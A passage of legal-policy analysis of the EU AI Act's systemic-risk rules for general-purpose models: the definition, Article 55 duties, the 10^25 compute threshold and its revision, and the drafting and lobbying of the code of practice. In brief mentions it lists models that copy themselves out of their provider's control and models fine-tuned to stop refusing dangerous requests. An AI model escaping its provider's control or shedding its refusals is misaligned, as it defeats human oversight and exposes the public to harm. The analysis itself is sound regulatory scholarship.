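Read literally, the middle of the sentence covers damage to health or fundamental rights because it is one way a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market. That fits the Act's legal basis, which is largely the EU's power to regulate the single market, but it would be strange to have to assess an epidemic's effect on trade before deciding whether it qualified. The explanatory text does not clarify this much. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant market impact because of its reach,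 whereas Article 3(65) ties every systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users in the EU, and 500 of them, or one in 100,000, end up in hospital after following its medical advice. Two officials could accept these figures and still disagree about whether 500 patients in a population of about 450 million are a "significant" impact. The provider might argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, because a weaker chatbot would have given worse advice, and that nobody could have foreseen the problem before release. How much evidence makes a harm "reasonably foreseeable" is a question of inductive risk.

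### Recital 110 and the missing list

Article 3(65) of the Act names interests to protect, such as public health, but not the risks to them, such as a model that helps someone make a virus. The articles therefore do not support the common account that the legislature fixed the categories of systemic risk and left only the methods to experts.

Recital 110 of the AI Act comes closest to listing the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals impose no duties themselves. The list in Recital 110 is open-ended ("include, but are not limited to") and begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, damage to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or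 discriminatory content.

A second group of examples consists of risks to which "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention":

- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that do not follow human intentions
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
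- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and violations of privacy
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

The drafters seem to have expected this list to grow, since they wrote "so far". They also listed self-copying models alongside discrimination without indicating which a provider should focus on when it cannot study everything at once.

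Parliament and the Council wrote a binding list of systemic risks in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms. It sets out four categories that very large platforms must assess, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, but does not define "systemic risk". The AI Act defines the term but leaves providers to work out the categories themselves or follow the code of practice, whose drafters chose four.

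Carey argues that this lets private parties define risk, including the companies whose models create it. He also calls the Act's thresholds and duties "empty", a phrase borrowed from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, because one cannot tell from them which dangers the law is meant to prevent. That criticism goes too far, because the definition excludes a good deal, such as a provider's own financial losses or an error that can affect only one customer. Neither the Commission nor the drafters of a code can rewrite the definition, since Article 97 includes no power over Article 3. The Court of Justice could also reject a reading that ignored fundamental rights altogether. Carey's argument about delegation is harder to answer, because the Act offers no criterion for choosing among the many risks that do fit the definition.

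### The duties in Article 55

Providers of models with systemic risk have four additional duties under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
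- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on

The most consequential gap is in the second duty. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not say how far. A company that cuts the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% has mitigated the risk, and so has one that cuts it to one in a million. The article sets no maximum level of risk and does not use the word "acceptable", so providers decide, at least at first, when they have done enough.

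The reporting duty looks more precise because the Act defines a serious incident, but that definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, while Article 55 concerns models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If thieves copied a dangerous model but had not yet used it, the theft would not obviously qualify.

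The timing of the first duty is also partly open to interpretation. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", while Article 55 sets no date. Article 2 exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, yet Article 55 obliges providers to assess risks that stem from development. Neither article explains how these provisions apply together to a model that a company has trained but not released.

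Parliament and the Council made a major choice by not requiring providers to get a licence before releasing a model, even one with systemic risk. They accepted that a harmful model might have to be corrected after its release, rather than hold back every model until an authority had approved it.

Article 55 applies only to the provider of the model. Carey considers this a gap, because a company that builds a product on such a model may have only light transparency duties, even though the risk reaches people through the product. He concedes that wider duties could overburden small companies and scatter responsibility for managing the risk.

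### How the chapter came about

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs. The Council wanted to apply the requirements for high-risk systems to "general purpose AI systems", but only after the Commission had adopted an implementing act on how to do so. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so the Council must have drafted most of its position before the public paid much attention to such systems.

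Parliament followed on 14 June 2023 with a text that instead placed duties directly on the providers of "foundation models", its name for large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Parliament did not limit these duties to a top tier of models.

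In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper, an informal document that states a position without formally committing a government to it. They opposed subjecting foundation models to "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", together with model cards, which are short public descriptions of how a model works and its limits. Under their proposal, European standards could follow later.

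Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on 9 December 2023. They met behind closed doors in a trilogue, the usual format for settling EU laws, and no public record shows who proposed what. The final text included a separate class of models with systemic risk, the compute threshold and codes of practice, none of which had been in the Council's or Parliament's position. Judging by the documents from before and after the talks, the result seems to be a compromise in which Parliament obtained binding duties while the three governments kept detailed rules out of the law.

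Parliament endorsed the negotiated text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. Elected politicians therefore voted on every word, but only as part of a finished package, and neither institution had held an ordinary public debate on the definition of systemic risk. Carey connects the definition's vagueness to its late arrival. A negotiator could reply that a list of systemic risks written in late 2023 would soon have been out of date, and that legislators with little evidence were right not to claim more certainty than they had.

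### What the 2026 amendment moved

The Digital Omnibus on AI moved some decisions to the legislature and others away from it. Parliament and the Council added the new ban and also set the dates on which the high-risk rules start to apply. Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, the Commission could have decided when those rules started, once standards and other support were ready, and the present dates would have been the latest possible. The legislature therefore kept the decision about how long people must wait for protection.

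Parliament and Council also decided when companies may use sensitive personal data to check AI for discrimination. A company may need to know people's ethnicity or religion to find out whether software discriminates against them, but EU law strictly protects such data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases. A new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI, subject to the same safeguards.

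In other areas the Commission gained power. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt delegated acts that limit some of the Act's requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, where the law on those products already gives equivalent or better protection. The limits must not reduce the "overall" level of protection. Product laws tend to focus on physical safety, while the AI Act also covers discrimination and human oversight. If the Commission interprets "overall" to mean that a gain in one kind of protection can offset a loss in another, it will be making significant value judgements.

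The Commission's second new power concerns machinery. Under the amendment, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machines, and the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission can also update the list of codes that shows which kinds of AI each testing body is competent to assess, which is among the most purely technical tasks in the Act.

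Parliament and Council also removed several of the Commission's implementing powers, including the power to approve codes of practice. The national representatives who would have voted on those implementing acts lost their vote. For example, the Commission previously had to adopt a binding template for how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. It will now publish guidance with a voluntary template, and the AI Board can only advise on that guidance.

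Parliament and the Council moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, among other areas. The Office may enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms when supervising the systems under its responsibility. Parliament and the Council wrote these coercive powers and their safeguards into the Act itself, in line with the Court's judgment on border patrols.

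Parliament and Council did not change the definition of systemic risk or Article 55 in the 2026 amendment. Haste may explain the open wording of 2023, but not why they kept it in 2026. The amendment was mainly meant to simplify the rules for AI systems and postpone some of them, so leaving the definition unchanged does not prove that legislators were satisfied with it. Still, they signed the amendment, which added a detailed new ban, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. That weakens the argument that the full legislative procedure is too slow for naming the harms that matter.

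## The compute threshold and the Commission's power to change it

Parliament and the Council set a compute threshold of 10^25 floating point operations in the Act's rules for the largest models and instructed the Commission to keep it up to date. That instruction could plausibly mean either that the stricter rules always cover a small group of leading models or that they cover more models every year.

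### How a model enters the stricter class

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended in July 2026, gives two ways a general-purpose model can count as a model with systemic risk. The model can have high-impact capabilities, as measured with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or the Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

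The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models but does not specify a test for them. Instead, it presumes that any model above the compute threshold has them. Compute is not harmful in itself, but a company can estimate it before the model exists, whereas capabilities can be tested only afterwards.

In principle, a model below the 10^25 threshold can also have high-impact capabilities. But in practice the threshold decides nearly every case, because the Commission interprets the duty to report a model narrowly. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), until a delegated act adds benchmarks, the duty applies only when a model passes 10^25 or when another company makes a very large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

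Article 52 of the AI Act gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or after the provider learns that it will. Since companies plan in advance how much compute they will use, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then, possibly months before anyone can use the model.

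Along with the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. It might use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is not among the most advanced, or show that the model poses no such risk despite its high-impact capabilities. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because in its view the risk remains and Article 55 already requires the provider to have them. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model is no longer classified as having systemic risk, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

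Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" for such an exception. In its guidelines, which no legislator voted on, the Commission added that the arguments must *manifestly* call the presumption into question. A demanding standard of proof keeps more borderline models in the class, so fewer dangerous models escape the duties that come with it, but more harmless ones carry duties they do not need.

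The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It must take into account seven criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
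- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Most of these are signs of capability, and the last two measure reach. None directly measures how much damage the model could do, although the mention of biological sequences suggests that the drafters had some dangers in mind. The annex does not weight the criteria. A model with 10,000 business users and mediocre abilities is presumed to have a high market impact, but the Commission still has to decide whether that is enough. The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act.

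A designated provider takes on the stricter duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months if new reasons have arisen since the decision.

Reports that the Commission has "designated" a particular model should be read with care, because most models in the class enter it by passing the threshold and need no designation. Even Reuters's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, by Foo, described the 2025 guidelines as help for models that the Commission "has determined have systemic risks". A website that names designated models is reliable on this point only if it can cite a Commission decision or the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish.

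### Estimating training compute

For many large language models, the guidelines give this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then calculating how to correct the parameter takes about four.

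Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This model's training compute is nearly four times the present threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the model would be well below it. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train on about 41 trillion tokens.

A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. With the figures the European Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks.

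The Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30%. The model above would exceed the threshold even with that error, since its true figure would be somewhere between 2.7 and 4.9 × 10^25. But the error can matter for a model near the threshold. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24, the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and the estimate would still be as accurate as the Commission asks.

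Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating the total. Providers must include compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, even samples they discard. They can leave out safety testing and failed experiments. When they train a model to imitate another, usually larger one (distillation), they can also leave out the compute used to train the parent model. A small model can therefore acquire much of a large model's ability while its own total stays below the 10^25 threshold.

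The threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer users' questions. Recital 111 counts only computation used to improve a model "prior to deployment", but many recent models give better answers because they reason at length after the user has asked a question.

### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The threshold is treated as a non-essential element of the law, so the usual procedure in Article 97 applies. The Commission drafts the change, consults national experts and adopts it. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if either extends the period. The new threshold can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission early that they will not object.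 Recital 111 also calls on the AI Office to consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts.

Under Article 290 of the treaty, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, which is 361 of the current 720, so a member who stays away in effect helps the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of both the number of member states and their populations. Neither institution can amend the draft. If the Commission chose 10^26 and most of Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, Parliament could only accept 10^26 or object and keep 10^25.

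The Commission holds this power for a first term of five years, until the end of July 2029. It must report on the power at least nine months before the term ends. The power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Either institution can also revoke it at any time, according to the amended Article 97 as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

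Revocation is a limited check because it leaves acts already in force unchanged. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and Parliament revoked the power a year later, the threshold would stay at 10^26 and the Commission could no longer lower it. Only a new law could do that, and only the Commission can propose one. Members of Parliament who think a new threshold is dangerous therefore have to win the vote against it within the objection period.

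Parliament and the Council have even less control when the Commission does nothing, because there is no act to object to. The word "shall" makes updating a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the timing open and the article sets no deadline. To prove the Commission had broken this duty, a critic would first have to show that the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, and people disagree about what that means.

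### Two readings of "state of the art"

The threshold can be read as relative, in which case it rises as the leading developers use more compute, and the stricter duties apply to whichever few models are ahead at the time. It can also be read as absolute, marking the amount of compute at which a model tends to become capable of serious harm. Every model above that amount then stays in the class, however many better ones appear.

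The two readings often call for different action after the same event:

| Event | Relative reading | Absolute reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips let leading developers use ten times as much compute | Raise the threshold | Leave it alone |
| Better algorithms produce the same abilities with a tenth of the compute | Leave it alone, unless only some developers have the new methods | Lower it |
| Society becomes better at blocking the harm, for example by fixing software flaws faster | Leave it alone | Raise it |
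| A model's abilities stay the same while the leaders improve | The model leaves the class | The model stays in the class |

Article 51(3) gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that may require an update. Hardware efficiency fits the relative reading best, since it makes large training runs common without making a run of a given size more dangerous. Algorithmic improvement is a greater concern on the absolute reading. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^24 in 2026. A threshold meant to catch models with that ability would have to fall by three quarters, and one raised to 10^26 would be 40 times too high.

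Most of the wording supports the relative reading. "State of the art" usually means the best that currently exists, and both the Act's definition and Recital 111 compare a model with "the most advanced" ones. The Commission also says in its guidelines that it expects the standard to change over time and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities". It will judge a provider's request for an exception against the leading models at the time of notification. How many models count as "leading" remains open, and the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge concludes that the Commission keeps broad leeway over this.

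The best evidence for the absolute reading is also in Recital 111. The legislature wanted thresholds to be "strong predictors" of both a model's capabilities and the "associated systemic risk". A threshold that rises only because the most advanced models have improved does not predict risk very well. The recital also attributes systemic risk to "particularly high" capabilities, without stating that a capability stops being risky once it becomes ordinary. Even the Commission's guidelines give two reasons for a changing standard, that capabilities increase and that risks evolve, which need not happen at the same rate.

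On balance, the text favours the relative reading, but a purely relative threshold would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rules. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model can give an untrained person useful help with making a virus. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the model would fall below it. Unless the Commission designated the model, its provider would then no longer have the four duties in Article 55, even though the model could still give the same help.

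A supporter of the relative reading can reasonably reply that by then dozens of other models may offer the same help, so guarding this one protects hardly anybody. They can add that the newest models are the ones nobody understands yet, and that the AI Office has limited staff. This argument is weaker if the other models are safe only because their providers were under the same duties, since a higher threshold would release many of them from those duties at once. It also depends on whether defences have improved by then, which researchers can investigate.

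If the threshold doesn't change, the relative reading could give two equally capable models different duties because of their release dates. A new company that releases a model in 2027 with the same abilities as the 405-billion-parameter model, and about the same training compute, could argue in its notification that its model is far from the most advanced. By the Commission's own standard, that argument should probably succeed. The provider of the older model made its notification when that model was close to the most advanced. Article 52 has an explicit reassessment procedure for models that the Commission designated, but none for models that entered the class through the presumption and were later overtaken.

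The Commission could reduce the conflict by raising the compute threshold and adding benchmarks for specific dangerous abilities, as Article 51(3) seems to allow. But these benchmarks would still have to measure high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission cannot change that definition by delegated act, so it could hardly use benchmarks to keep an old model in the systemic-risk class permanently.

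People who agree on every measurement, including how fast algorithms improve and which models can help with a virus, could still want different thresholds, because measurement cannot settle whether the law should concentrate on the newest models or on every model above a certain level of danger. That choice also moves risk between providers and the public. By the test used for other decisions under the Act, it is a value judgement, and the legislature only partly made it.

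### The dispute over an update

The number of models above the threshold is rising quickly. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had used at least 10^25 operations. The figure is a minimum because it excludes undisclosed models and anything released after the count. Some of the count is guesswork, because Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores where developers publish no details.

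Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would only temporarily limit the number of models covered. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Extrapolating from current trends, it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore soon cover about as many models as Epoch AI first counted above 10^25. To keep the class small, the Commission would have to raise the threshold repeatedly, each time with a new delegated act.

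Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that by the summer of 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

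France and Germany's reason, the burden on national companies, fits badly with the legal test in Article 51(3), which lets the Commission change the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The Commission could still justify the number the two governments want by pointing out that leading models now use far more than 10^25 operations. That reason would be safer if someone challenged the change in court.

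Bengio's position, as Bertuzzi describes it, includes a way for providers to contest their classification, which simply raising the threshold would not. The Act already lets them do this, so the experts presumably wanted a clearer or easier route. Under a low threshold with a workable rebuttal, each provider has to produce the evidence to get a harmless model out of the class, whereas under a high threshold the Commission has to find dangerous models that fall below it and designate them one at a time. Providers know much more about their models than the Commission does, which is an argument for the low threshold, although a small company may struggle to afford the paperwork.

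When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, the technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal did not raise an "outdated compute threshold", Euronews (2025) reported. Parliament and the Council could have set a new threshold during the negotiations that followed, but they left Articles 51 and 52 as they were.

In February 2026, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) described an internal Commission list that gave low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on the same document, includes a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. Raising the threshold without working on the criteria could cause trouble, because more of the dangerous models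 would fall below the threshold and the Commission would depend more on the criteria to designate them.

By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the following months, and that the Commission had to balance keeping up with the market against giving companies predictable rules.

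Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations in late November 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published a delegated act changing it by early December. Even if the Commission adopted one that month, the new threshold could not apply before March 2027 unless Parliament and the Council both agreed to let it take effect early.

A fixed threshold covers more models each year, which is roughly what the absolute reading would produce if algorithms did not improve. So although the Commission has described high-impact capabilities in relative terms, leaving the threshold unchanged has had largely the same effect as an absolute definition. This burdens providers of mid-sized models and gives the public more oversight than the Commission's own interpretation would.

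### Numbers set without a delegated act

The Commission has been quicker to set thresholds in guidelines. The guidelines of 18 July 2025 add two compute thresholds that are not in the Act. The Commission consulted the public for a month and showed an earlier version to the AI Board on 30 June. Member states had no vote, and Parliament had no period in which to object.

The lower of the two thresholds helps determine whether the Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies. The Act defines such models using terms such as "significant generality", which give a small developer little guidance. The European Commission therefore treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count even at 10^24 operations, and an unusually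 versatile model below 10^23 can still qualify.

The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, a tenth of the final figure, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explained in a footnote that several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and non-profit research groups, and that it judged them unrepresentative of the models that *should* be in scope. The change may well be sensible, since copyright paperwork for a university experiment has little benefit. But the Commission was still deciding who should carry the law's burdens, and it did so by correcting a list of examples.

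The remaining examples also show that training compute is only loosely related to model size. A recital of the Act associates generality with models of at least a billion parameters, and the Commission chose a threshold of 10^23 operations as the typical training compute for a model of that size. One of its examples has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another exceeds it with 600 million parameters, at 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

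The second threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission generally regards such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model on this scale also takes on the stricter duties.

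The rule is meant to identify changes that significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a reasonable sign of new capabilities but a poor sign of new risks, because someone who downloads an open model and trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests may need only a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider, since the one-third figure is an indication and the test is whether the change is significant. However, a modifier who checks only the figure will conclude that the duties do not apply. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one-third and expects the rule to matter more in future.

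In the same guidelines, the Commission also settled some questions that Article 55 leaves open. It treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the main training run and expects providers to assess systemic risks from then on, including before release. It also counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents that providers must report, including the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying itself out of its provider's control. These interpretations do not bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

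## How the code of practice was written and what force it has

The Commission wrote its 2025 guidelines itself but had 13 outside experts draft the code of practice for general-purpose models. This arrangement has hardly any precedent in EU rule-making. Under the EU's data protection law and the Digital Services Act, companies and associations draft the codes they will use. European standards come from committees that must seek consensus. The experts who drafted this code could, and at times did, adopt measures that most participants opposed.

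### What Article 56 asks for

Under Article 56 of the Act, whose current text appears in *Codes of Practice*, an online copy, a code should cover at least the duties of all general-purpose providers in Article 53 and the stricter ones in Article 55. The article names four topics:

- how providers keep their technical documentation up to date
- how detailed the public summary of training content should be
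- what kinds of systemic risk there are in the EU and, where appropriate, where they come from
- how providers assess, manage and document those risks

The article requires measures for managing risks to be proportionate and to take account of how severe and how probable each risk is. It gives no guidance on choosing the risks, and the Act's definition of systemic risk leaves open which harms matter most. Parliament and the Council therefore left that value judgement to whoever would write the code.

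Article 56 does not assign anyone to write the code of practice. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code. Civil society, industry, academia, independent experts and downstream providers, which build products on other companies' models, "may support the process". The article does not mention Parliament and has no rule for settling disagreements. The AI Office and the AI Board must aim for a code that takes account of everyone with an interest, "including affected persons".

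The AI Office kept one of the four topics, the training summary, for itself. It wrote the template and asked participants in the code process once for written comments. All providers must fill in the template, whereas signing the code is voluntary.

### A year of drafting

The AI Office opened a public consultation and a call for participants on 30 July 2024, just before the Act entered into force. It received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

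Participants joined one or more of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk, with one for identifying and assessing it, one for technical safeguards and one for providers' internal governance.

The AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, and they worked without pay. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. A majority worked for institutions in the United States, Britain or Canada. All signed a confidentiality declaration, so until July 2030 they need the AI Office's written approval to disclose details of the drafting.

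The chairs wrote three drafts before the final text:

| Date | Version | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 36 pages |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 66 pages, now with commitments, measures and performance indicators |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Four documents with 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | Three separately authored chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

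Participants commented on every draft, in writing and in meetings. The AI Office planned to appoint one chair to coordinate all the groups but never did, and the groups' work diverged. By the third draft, the copyright rules were in dense legal prose, while the safety rules came with drawings and a glossary.

The second draft also contained a note from the AI Office, which pointed out that the Act already defines "systemic risk" and suggested that the draft's discussion of the term might belong in the Office's own guidelines. Three months into the drafting, it was still unsettled who should explain this term, which is central to the Act's strictest rules.

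Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force, but the final text came more than two months late. Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt* attributes the delay mainly to the coordination needed among the chairs, the AI Office and other Commission departments.

### Who influenced the text

The Commission announced in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that it had "received" a text "developed by 13 independent experts". But according to Goethe University Frankfurt, whose law professor Alexander Peukert co-chaired the work on copyright, the Commission's influence on the code "can hardly be overstated". The chairs coordinated every draft with the Commission's hierarchy before releasing it, and sometimes received detailed feedback. The code could also have no legal effect without the Commission's approval. The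 university has some reason to share out responsibility for the code, but Peukert saw the process from the inside, and two months of extra coordination are consistent with the university's account.

The companies had a different kind of influence, because a voluntary code is of little use if no large developer signs it. Governments had less influence. The AI Board set up its steering group on general-purpose models only at the end of 2024, after drafting had begun, and national authorities played no part because none was yet operational. However, Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* shows that he discussed the final version with the German, Italian and Finnish governments in the last week of June 2025.

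In April 2025 the law professor Martin Ebers criticized the drafting process in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* for having no structured rules, transparency or democratic safeguards, and for lacking input from Parliament and oversight from member states. The complaint about input goes too far, since the chairs met members of Parliament and the AI Board during the drafting. But those meetings didn't give either body control over the text, which nobody voted on. Ebers is right about the rules, because codes are governed only by Article 56, whereas an EU regulation governs how standards bodies work.

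It is therefore hard to say who is responsible for what the code contains. The chairs wrote it but could not give it legal effect. The companies could refuse to sign it, and the Commission and the Board could refuse to endorse it, but officially none of them wrote it. Signing and endorsement took three weeks after publication, which suggests that the main parties had already settled their differences in private.

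This may not matter much for a purely technical measure, because outsiders can test whether it works. It matters more for a value judgement, because people who disagree with it need to know whom to hold to account. In *Pfizer*, the court left political institutions to decide what level of risk is acceptable because they answer to Parliament. The Commission answers to Parliament for endorsing the code, but it can tell MEPs that independent experts made the choices.

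### The complaint about industry access

The most detailed criticism of the process is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, based on interviews with insiders and leaked lobby papers. The chairs held special workshops for model providers, and 15 of the companies invited, nearly half, were American. Some 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said they never received the promised minutes.

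In the meetings open to everyone, participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote for the ones they liked. They could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. A workshop for civil society took place only after the third draft. According to one participant, the organisers warned then that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, walked out of the process.

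Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone could take part "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's notice about the first provider workshop, in which it promised providers "special workshops" with the chairs at each stage, in addition to the plenary.

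Article 56 is a better defence of treating providers differently, because it lets them "participate" and others only "support", so the legislature expected a difference. Providers are also the only ones who have to comply and who can sign, and they know best how their models work. The chairs were also free to meet anyone who asked. Peukert, one of the chairs, publicly listed at least eight meetings with AI developers, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and five with a photo agency, a news agency and publishers' associations. However, his list covers only one chair, and his subject was copyright, where the other side also consists of organised businesses. Small rights groups with one or two people following the code would have found it harder to hold that many meetings.

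A company that trains models has the expertise to tell the chairs whether a test is feasible and what it costs, but it has no special insight into how bad mass discrimination is compared with a delayed product. Yet Google and Microsoft lobbied on that kind of question too. Corporate Europe Observatory found that both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the mandatory risks to the optional ones, and in the third draft it did. The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the chairs may have had their own reasons, such as doubts about whether the risk fits the Act's definition.

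The copyright rules also became weaker between the second and third drafts. A duty to carry out copyright checks on third-party datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. One participant from a non-profit organisation said that the industry resisted the copyright rules far more strongly than it resisted outside evaluation.

The two campaign groups also criticised the consultants who supported the AI Office. The lead firm, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies. A professor of public management whom the groups consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders said that the consultants mostly prepared meetings and summarised comments, but anyone who summarises hundreds of comments for busy drafters has some influence over which ones they notice.

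Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. EPD, a network of organisations that promote democracy, objected that only 11% of participants came from civil society and nearly half from industry. Both can be right, because most of the industry does not develop large models, but these counts don't measure who got to speak to the chairs.

By June 2025 the criticism had shifted to the final negotiations. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until that year, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, a think tank. "Exclusive" may be too strong, since three governments discussed the final version with Peukert that month. Their more important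 argument was that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by whether large companies signed it, so the companies could threaten not to sign unless the chairs weakened the text. Meta had announced in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign.

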